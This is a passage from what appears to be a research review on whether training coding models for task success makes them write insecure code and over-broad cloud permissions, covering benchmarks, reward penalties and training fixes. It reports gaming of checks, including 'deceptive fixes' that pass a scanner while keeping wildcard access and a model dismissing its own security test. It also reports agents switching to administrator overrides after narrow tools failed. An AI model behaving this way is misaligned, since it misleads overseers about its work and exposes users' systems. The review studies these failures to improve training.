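Correct programs also passed the original tests, so the model had little to gain by writing wrong ones. Similarly, a model would gain little by using wildcards when everything runs as administrator, because narrower permissions would pass too. Zhang used short tasks and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than leading coding models. Larger models might be better at finding mistakes that earn reward.

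Rewarding only task success can leave a model with bad habits even when those habits don't help it succeed. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as reading a record before changing it. Breaking a rule did not affect whether the task succeeded. Agents rewarded only for success broke rules in nearly every episode. Agents that were also penalised for violations, and given credit and examples for following the rules, almost never did. On a separate set of command-line tasks, the penalty reduced harmful actions from 3.71 per episode to 0.66. Success rates were low and statistically similar under both rewards, at around 10%.

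Li and Shi compare two rewards, so their results don't show whether training on success made the agents worse than before. But their analysis explains why such training might fail to correct a habit. In a method like GRPO, attempts at a task have no effect when they all earn the same reward. If eight access policies all pass, the narrowest gets no more credit than the broadest.

Even a reward that includes security may change little. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) first used examples to teach Qwen 3.5 35B, a medium-sized open model, to plan for security and test for flaws. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of 0.5 for code that worked but was insecure, and 1 for code that worked and was secure. On tasks that involved building a web application's back end from scratch, reinforcement learning raised the share of solutions that worked from 47.7% to 51.0%,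 and the share that both worked and were secure from 32.2% to 33.9%. About two thirds of the working solutions were secure both before and after this stage, so the rise in secure solutions came from the model writing more working code rather than from making working code safer.

On tasks in existing projects, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 12.7% to 14.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. A version trained with a reward only for working code would show how much the security part of the reward contributed.

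### How much working code is also secure?

SusVibes, the benchmark of feature requests in existing projects, first appeared in December 2025. To build it, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, removed code that had once contained a real vulnerability and asked an agent to write it again, much as Yu and colleagues did for *A.S.E 2.0*. Separate tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether it was secure.

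SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, which wrote working code most often, produced a working solution for 57.0% of tasks and a working, secure one for 11.8%, so about four fifths of its working solutions were insecure. The agents had received a general reminder to consider security, so the insecure share may be higher when prompts ask only for working code. The vulnerabilities cover 79 categories, many of which have little to do with permissions. For instance, one login function responded faster in some cases, which could reveal which usernames exist.

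Newer agents write much more working code, but most of it still fails the security tests. In the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), an extension of SusVibes by the security vendor Endor Labs, GPT-5.5 in the Cursor coding tool had the top security score. It solved 84.9% of tasks, but only 24.0% securely. Claude Opus 4.6 in the same tool solved the same share of tasks, but only 11.2% securely, so models that are equally good at writing working code can differ widely in how often that code is secure.

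Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in October 2026. They built 450 tasks in seven programming languages from 150 vulnerabilities and wrote prompts that never mentioned security. Six leading models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that both worked and was secure, at 25.1%.

The models did worst when security depended on a policy that the request did not state. Across all six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced working, secure code, compared with 18.3% for access-control tasks and 0.7% for tasks about withholding sensitive information. Wu and colleagues suggest that the focus on training agents to pass tests could be responsible, but they did not test this explanation. The models could also have done worse because they lacked information about who should have access.

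Their review of 120 failed attempts suggests several causes. GLM-5.3 tended to allow actions by default when the specification was ambiguous. Kimi K3 sometimes noticed a security problem through one of its own tests, then decided the test was too strict. A model that learned to prioritize working code might develop both habits. But Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability, which fits imitation better.

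### Would secure code have failed the tests?

Training models to pass functional tests can favor insecure code only if secure code passes less often. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that secure code often passes at about the same rate. When they added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of the four models they retested, while the share of working solutions changed by no more than 2.5 points. A reward based on these tests would therefore have done little to favor either secure or insecure code.

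SusVibes suggests a larger loss of task success. Asking Claude 4 Sonnet to list likely security weaknesses before coding raised its secure score from 11.8% to 14.5% but reduced its working solutions from 57.0% to 50.0%. Telling it the relevant type of weakness raised the secure score to 15.1% and reduced working solutions only to 55.4%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may have focused too much on security and neglected other requirements, so the drop may come from distraction rather than from the protections themselves. Either way, training on tests alone would discourage the model from listing weaknesses first.

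### Do models become less secure as they improve?

Zhao and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the newer Gemini 3 Pro. On tasks that all four tested models could solve, 30.4% of the older model's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% of the newer model's. They conclude that current post-training improves function far more than security. But the two Geminis may also differ in their initial training data and in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The result also depends on the agent software, since Gemini 3 Pro was the most secure of the four models when run in SWE-agent.

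A longer series of models shows no such decline. These are Endor Labs' results for Claude models in Claude Code, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.8% | 12.3% | 18% |
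| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |

The last column stays flat and then rises, but it should fall if better test performance came mainly from weaker security. However, Anthropic may have trained the later models specifically to write secure code, which could hide a harmful effect of rewarding success.

Two other results count against a strong version of the reward explanation. Three of the eleven models in ToolPrivBench unnecessarily used powerful tools in fewer than 10% of scenarios, even though those tools always worked on the first call. Shaw found no correlation between the validity of models' cloud templates and their scanner findings. This is weaker evidence because a template can be valid even if its program lacks the permissions it needs.

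The AWS experiment is more informative because it shows how much a model could have gained from granting broad access. Claude Opus 4.6's policies worked far more often when the prompt told it to fill in blanks and use wildcards if unsure. A model trained heavily on tasks like these, where permissions were enforced and excess access wasn't penalised, should have learned to do this without being told. The narrow, often broken policies it wrote without that instruction suggest that it had little training of this kind, or that other training counteracted it.

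## How could training change the defaults?

Training with worked examples and rewards can make models choose narrower access, at least in simulations. In the most relevant experiment, combining the two cut one small model's unnecessary use of powerful tools from 64.9% of scenarios to 27.0%. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to write tighter cloud permissions and then measured what it grants when the prompt describes only what the code should do. The hardest part of such training is probably grading, which has to detect excess access without teaching the model to write policies that don't work.

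### Teaching by example

The most direct method is to show a model many requests with good answers and train it to reproduce the answers. *GenSIaC* did this for the server configuration tools Ansible, Chef and Puppet. The researchers collected about 11,000 public scripts in which a detection program had found weaknesses, such as an unrestricted address or a default user with administrator rights. GPT-4 then wrote a request that each script would answer. The training answer was the original script with a comment added above the weak line, like this:

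```
# Security smell! Unrestricted IP address
memcached_listen_ip: "0.0.0.0"
```

In another 11,000 examples, the model received a finished script and had to return it with the comments added.

The training greatly improved the warnings. The researchers scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of weaknesses that get one. For CodeLlama-13B, an open model from 2023, the score rose from 0.276 to 0.771 when it wrote scripts and from 0.303 to 0.858 when it reviewed them. GPT-4, without the training, scored 0.549 for writing and 0.592 for reviewing. The gain was smaller for unrestricted addresses in new scripts, where CodeLlama-13B rose from 0.267 to 0.552 but stayed below GPT-4's 0.744. GPT-4 also graded the scripts and judged that the trained model's worked more often.

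But the port stays open in these examples, so the training teaches a model to write the weak setting and warn about it. The researchers justify this by saying that many weaknesses can't be fixed without information from the user, which is true of a missing password but not of a disabled signature check. The test is also weak evidence about defaults, because its prompts asked the models to report weaknesses. Without that request, the untrained models rarely reported any.

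When the researchers trained CodeLlama only on reviewing scripts, its reviewing score rose to 0.850, but its score for warnings in scripts it wrote was 0.244, slightly below the untrained model's. Learning to spot a weakness evidently doesn't teach a model to act on it while writing, so training examples need to show the behavior developers want. Transfer between tools was also uneven. A model trained on Chef and Puppet barely improved at writing Ansible scripts, going from 0.371 to 0.417. Terraform, which the researchers did not test, might need its own examples.

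Researchers had already used examples to make models write safer ordinary program code. SVEN (2023), by Jingxuan He and Martin Vechev, used functions from before and after security fixes to learn how to steer a model without changing its weights. SafeCoder (2024) mixed security fixes with general coding examples to keep the model useful. ProSec (2025) generated tasks likely to elicit vulnerable code, then trained the model to prefer the repaired version. PurpCode (2025) taught models security rules before applying reinforcement learning.

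ProSec's method would suit access policies well. Filieri and colleagues searched for the smallest working policy for each of their test programs, starting with a broad policy that worked and ending with a narrow one that also worked. Each search therefore produced two answers to the same request that differ only in excess permissions. Training a model to prefer the narrower one would expose it to a difference that functional tests miss, because both policies work.

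### Rewarding narrow tools

Yang and colleagues, who built ToolPrivBench, also trained three small Qwen models to avoid unnecessary privilege. They first showed the models 1,994 worked examples written by a much larger Qwen model. The examples showed how to compare the access each tool grants, recognize temporary errors and keep to the narrow tools. They then used reinforcement learning on 1,199 new scenarios with simulated tools. As in the benchmark, only the narrow tools failed at first.

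The reward ranked the possible outcomes:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finished the task with narrow tools only | 1 |
| Tried every narrow tool before using a broad one | 0.3 |
| Neither finished nor used a broad tool too early | 0.1 |
| Used a broad tool before trying every narrow one | −1 |

A small adjustment also discouraged long answers. Under this scheme, a model gets a higher reward for leaving a task unfinished than for finishing it by using a broad tool too early, which reverses the incentive created by rewarding success alone.

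The next table shows how often the trained models used broad tools unnecessarily, and their scores on general tests before and after training:

| Model | Unnecessary broad tools | General knowledge | Arithmetic problems | Choosing tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 39.7% | 78.0 → 77.4 | 95.2 → 93.3 | 79.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.0% | 81.6 → 81.3 | 96.0 → 95.0 | 79.4 → 79.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 18.9% | 80.3 → 79.6 | 95.8 → 95.2 | 67.5 → 65.8 |

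The training reduced general ability only slightly, although Qwen3-4B's score on choosing tools fell by more than three points. In one scenario, the tool for correcting an article's timestamp returned a temporary error. Before training, Qwen3-4B switched to an administrator's override. After training, it submitted a correction request through the normal editorial process, retried when the request timed out, and succeeded.

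The worked examples were necessary. When Yang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, its reward collapsed to near zero. They suggest that the model could not yet produce valid sequences of tool calls often enough to learn from them. When the model was trained on the examples first, its reward during reinforcement learning came close to the maximum. But it still used broad tools unnecessarily in 18.9% of the benchmark's scenarios, so the habit of avoiding them seems to have transferred only partly to new situations, even ones built to the same design. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, without this training, used broad tools unnecessarily in 2.6% of scenarios.

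### Do general safety training and instructions help?

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not produce the same improvement. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that teaches agents to turn down harmful tasks, on two other small models:

| Model | Harmfulness score | Refused harmful tasks | Unnecessary broad tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4 → 10.5 | 0% → 79.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
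| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 → 6.7 | 21.6% → 85.8% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

Both models became much less willing to do harm, but one of them used broad tools more often than before. This makes sense because the requests in ToolPrivBench are harmless, so a model that has learned to look for bad requests has no reason to refuse them. Enrolling a student, for example, is a reasonable request, and the agent can go wrong only by using a broader tool than it needs.

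Instructions worked better. Yang and colleagues told the models in the prompt to prefer the least powerful tool, avoid elevated permissions and retry before escalating. This reduced unnecessary use of broad tools, but the effect weakened once narrow tools had failed. Training reduced unnecessary use further. Adding a sentence about security to the prompt also improved many of the programs discussed earlier, but those models were mostly writing new code rather than recovering from errors.

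### How large a penalty would permissions need?

An access policy could earn a reward for working and lose some of it for granting too much:

```
reward = success − λ × excess
```

Here λ (lambda) sets how much excess costs. In the invented example from the previous section, a narrow policy for the upload service works 75% of the time, a wildcard for the storage service 95%, and a full wildcard 99%. Suppose a grader assigns them excess scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. These are the average rewards, with the best policy for each λ in bold:

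| λ | Narrow policy | Service-level wildcard | Full wildcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.95 | **0.99** |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.925 | **0.94** |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | **0.85** | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | **0.75** | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The full wildcard earns the highest reward until λ reaches 0.08, where the penalty on its extra 0.5 of excess cancels out its four-point advantage in success. The service-level wildcard earns the most from there until λ reaches 0.4, and the narrow policy earns the most above that. If a developer set λ to 0.2, full wildcards would disappear and the developer might think the problem was solved, but the model would be learning to give every program complete control of a service.

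Even with a penalty above 0.4, the narrow policy fails a quarter of the time. The penalty changes which kind of policy earns the most reward, but it contains no information about which permissions a program needs. The model can learn that only from the other half of the reward, which is still higher for narrow policies that work than for those that don't.

If the agent can correct its mistakes, a much smaller penalty is enough. If it can use error messages to repair 90% of failures, whichever policy it started with, the success rates become 97.5%, 99.5% and 99.9%. The gaps between them shrink to a tenth of their former size, and so do the thresholds. The narrow policy then gets the highest reward whenever λ is above 0.04, provided the agent's repairs don't add excess permissions. An environment that enforces permissions and allows several attempts therefore looks more promising than one that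 grades a single answer.

### Why the reward must also punish excessive tightness

A heavy penalty creates the opposite problem, favoring policies too restrictive to work. On a harder task, the narrow policy might work 10% of the time and the service-level wildcard 60%. With λ above 1, the narrow policy still gets the higher reward. A policy that allows nothing gets 0, only 0.1 less than the narrow policy, so training would do little to discourage it.

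Multiplying the two parts of the reward instead of subtracting one from the other reduces this problem:

```
reward = success × (1 − λ × excess)
```

With λ at 1, the narrow policy still scores higher on the original task, 0.75 to 0.475. On the harder task, the service-level wildcard scores higher, 0.30 to 0.10. Training then rewards the model for writing the narrowest policy it can manage, but not for giving up on a program that is difficult for it.

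*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a similar combination for ordinary code, because empty code would always count as safe. Its reward for secure code is high only if the new version also keeps the structure of the code the model wrote before training, so safe but unusable answers score lower. Comparing structure takes less work than running tests, but it would suit cloud templates less well. Securing a storage bucket may require several new resources, such as an access policy and a log, and a reward for resembling the original could penalize those additions.

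The ToolPrivBench training doesn't test whether a model grants wider access when a task requires it. Its narrow tools always work in the end, so a model that had learned never to use a broad tool would get a perfect score. If a program were refused access because it did need another permission, and only a broad tool could do the job, the reward in the table above would give the model at most 0.3, and only after it had tried three tools that could not. Training for real configurations would need to include some tasks that require wider access and give full credit for granting it.

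In *Avaliação simétrica de detecção e over-blocking na geração de políticas OPA/Rego*, Rodrigues, Santin and colleagues show that a one-sided score can be misleading. They asked five models to write policies that inspect a Terraform deployment plan and block it if it is insecure. They paired each of 30 insecure plans with a secure one, which in most cases differed in a single setting. A policy passed the paired test only if it blocked the insecure plan and allowed the secure one.

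On a first attempt, GPT-4o's policies blocked the insecure plan in 85.6% of runs but passed the paired test in only 28.9%. In another version of the experiment, the model listed the plan's weaknesses before writing the policy, then corrected any errors in the policy's form. Detection rose to 92.2%, but the paired score fell to zero. Every policy that the researchers could test against a secure twin blocked the twin as well. Of the other four models, three also did worse on the paired test and o3-mini improved slightly, but only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant. The experiment involved no training, but a reward for detection alone would have favored the version that also blocked secure plans.

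### What could a grader count as excess?

The overpermissioning factor gives the clearest standard. Finding the smallest working policy takes many runs of the program, but developers would only have to find it once per training task.

The factor needs rescaling before it can serve as a penalty, and the choice of scale matters as much as the choice of λ. Suppose the wildcard for the storage service allows 100 times as many actions as the upload service needs, and the full wildcard allows 10,000 times as many. If excess rises in proportion to the factor and the full wildcard scores 1, the service-level wildcard scores only about 0.01. The subtractive reward above would then need a λ of about 20 for the narrow policy to earn the higher reward. If each tenfold increase adds 0.25 instead, the two wildcards score 0.5 and 1, the values in the example.

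Counting actions still misses policies that cover every bucket. A grader can catch these by testing both requests that should succeed and requests that should fail. For the upload service, it could check that the policy allows storing and fetching a file in the right bucket, but not reading another bucket, deleting a database or creating an administrator. The requests that should fail test resources and conditions as well as actions. A solver like the one Vatsa and colleagues used could help write them by finding requests that a model's policy allows but a reference policy denies.

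For whole templates, a grader can check the deployment plan, which Terraform can produce before it builds anything. The plan shows what the template would build, with variables filled in and conditions decided. Checking it avoids one of the errors in Vanta's scoring, where a setting computed by a condition never appeared in the template's text. Plans aren't always available, though. *TerraProbe* could compare plans for only 14 of the 68 repaired real-world files, mostly because the others were missing parts of the surrounding project. Supplying stand-ins for the missing parts raised the number to 45.

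### When a clean scan earns the reward

Running a scanner takes much less work than any of these methods, so developers may be tempted to reward a model for passing one. But a scanner can't grade programs if it flags none of them. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 60% of its reward for working code and 40% for code that Bandit, a scanner for Python, doesn't flag. In the pilot evaluation, Bandit flagged none of the programs, so they all received the full 40%, and that part of the reward could not guide training.

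A model might also pass the scanner without tightening any permissions. For example, if a rule forbids `"Action": "*"`, a policy that lists `"s3:*"`, `"iam:*"` and the equivalent for every other service passes and grants the same access.

*TerraProbe* looked for such cases, which it calls deceptive fixes, among repairs to Terraform files. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the one Checkov finding it was asked to fix from 80 of 96 files, but only 10 files had no findings left. Reviewers could compare the plans before and after repair for 37 files. All 23 repairs to planted flaws were genuine, but 10 of the 14 repairs to real projects were deceptive. In one of these, the model split a storage permission into two statements. One named specific resources, and the other kept the wildcard, so the program could still reach every bucket. Training that rewarded a clean result for the targeted rule would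 make such repairs more common.

The numbers are doubtful, however. Nine of the ten deceptive fixes involve a rule called CKV2_AWS_11, which *TerraProbe* describes as a check for wildcards in access policies. But according to Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*, the company's rule with the matching number, APPSEC2_AWS_11, checks whether a private network logs its traffic. The company also maintains Checkov, so the two are probably the same rule. If so, turning on the logs was a genuine fix, and the wildcard was a separate problem. Some repairs may have introduced the wildcard, since Rodrigues and colleagues note that these logs need their own IAM role, but *TerraProbe* reports that the wildcards were there before.

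*TerraProbe* also states that the deceptive fixes passed every automated check, but nine of the ten introduced a new Checkov finding. The 71% rate is therefore weak evidence of how often models evade scanners, though the `"s3:*"` example shows that the loophole exists.

Adding more checks helps but can leave other loopholes open. Chauhan counts a repair as successful only if the file is still readable, the original finding is gone and no new finding has appeared. By this standard, 32% to 50% of single attempts succeeded, compared with 68% to 92% when the models received feedback and could try again. But in a file with several resources, deleting the faulty one could satisfy all three conditions. Chauhan measures the size of each change but doesn't use it to judge success, and doesn't test whether the infrastructure still works. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* recommends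 combining several signals because a model can learn to exploit any single one. For permissions, at least one of those signals should come from running the program.

*TerraProbe* suggests another use for deceptive fixes, which is to pair each one with a genuine repair and train models to prefer the repair. It also provides a short script that counts wildcard resources in a finished plan. A grader could use this script but would need to allow some wildcards, because AWS accepts only a wildcard for certain actions, such as listing all of an account's buckets.

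### Could training teach models to ask?

Penalizing permissive configurations can't teach a model the office's IP addresses. If the request doesn't give them, the model can open port 22 to everyone, guess the addresses, or ask for them. Ordinary training gives it little reason to ask, because a question uses up a turn and brings no reward when the environment has no user to answer.

A simulated user who answers the model's questions would change this. The earlier study of clarifying questions for cloud templates used a second model to answer from a reference design, and a training environment could do the same. Each question should carry a penalty, or the model will learn to ask about everything. Suppose a question subtracts 0.05 from the reward and the answer raises the narrow policy's success rate from 75% to 95%. Asking first then earns 0.90. Under the subtractive reward, this beats both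 wildcards when λ is above 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the narrow policy without the question.

Evidence from Terraform suggests that missing information causes many failures that look like a lack of skill. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) tested models on 186 tasks, checking each template against a written policy and letting the models revise after errors. Of the policy failures that remained, 79% were due to missing information, and the models could resolve them once they saw the policy's text. Rewarding a model for meeting requirements it can't see would mostly train it to guess what that set of tasks expects. Showing it the requirements, or letting it ask for them, would teach the more useful habit of working from stated requirements.

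Models could also learn to state their assumptions, as the comments in *GenSIaC* do in a limited way. A comment such as "this port accepts connections from anywhere" helps only users who read the file before deploying it, and rewarding warnings alone could make a model more likely to write the weak setting. It would be safer to train models to write templates that state the assumption and won't deploy until the user supplies the missing value.

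### What developers say they train for

The nearest thing to a developer's account is *TerraFormer* (Jana, Davidson and colleagues, 2026), by a team made up mostly of AWS researchers. They trained models to write Terraform with worked examples followed by reinforcement learning. They guided the training with automatic checks of whether a template was well formed, could be deployed and complied with policies. According to Chauhan, the resulting 14-billion-parameter model outperformed models 50 times its size on correctness and security compliance. A template can comply with every policy and still allow more than its program needs, so compliance doesn't guarantee least privilege. But the work shows that a cloud provider's researchers consider such training practical.

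Including security among the checks used in training probably matters. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* gave models repeated feedback on whether their templates deployed, without training them. Depending on the model, between 54.6% and 91.6% of the templates eventually deployed, but security compliance was only 8.4%.

The companies behind the leading models don't appear to have published comparable accounts of how they train for permissions, so it is impossible to tell whether Claude 4.6 Sonnet's low rate on ToolPrivBench comes from training targeting least privilege, more general training in caution, or greater ability.

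### Changing the tools and platforms instead

Some defaults are easier to fix outside the model. Claude Opus 4.6's access policies failed mostly because it left bucket names blank, and a program can often look those names up. AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026) announced in May that the company's tool for deriving policies from code can now match a program's calls with the resources defined in its Terraform files, so the policy for a program that fetches files from S3 names the actual bucket instead of using a wildcard. A coding agent could run the tool and then remove the unneeded actions, since the tool tends to allow more actions than the model does.

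Changing a platform's default protects more people than retraining a model, which helps only those who use the new model. S3 buckets were already private by default, but since April 2023 AWS has also turned on its block on public access for every new bucket. Unless someone turns the block off, it prevents a mistaken public setting from exposing the files, whether an engineer, an old model or a new one wrote that setting. Services that host AI-written applications could similarly keep them private until the owner decides otherwise. But this works only where one setting suits nearly everyone, so a platform can't set a default for which customers may read which records.

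Strict platforms also produce more errors, and the result depends on how the model responds to them. If Supabase turned on row-level security for every new table, a missing access rule would leave the page empty, and an agent might fix the page by giving everyone access to the table. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that training would help more than instructions in that situation, because the instructions became less effective after a tool had failed.
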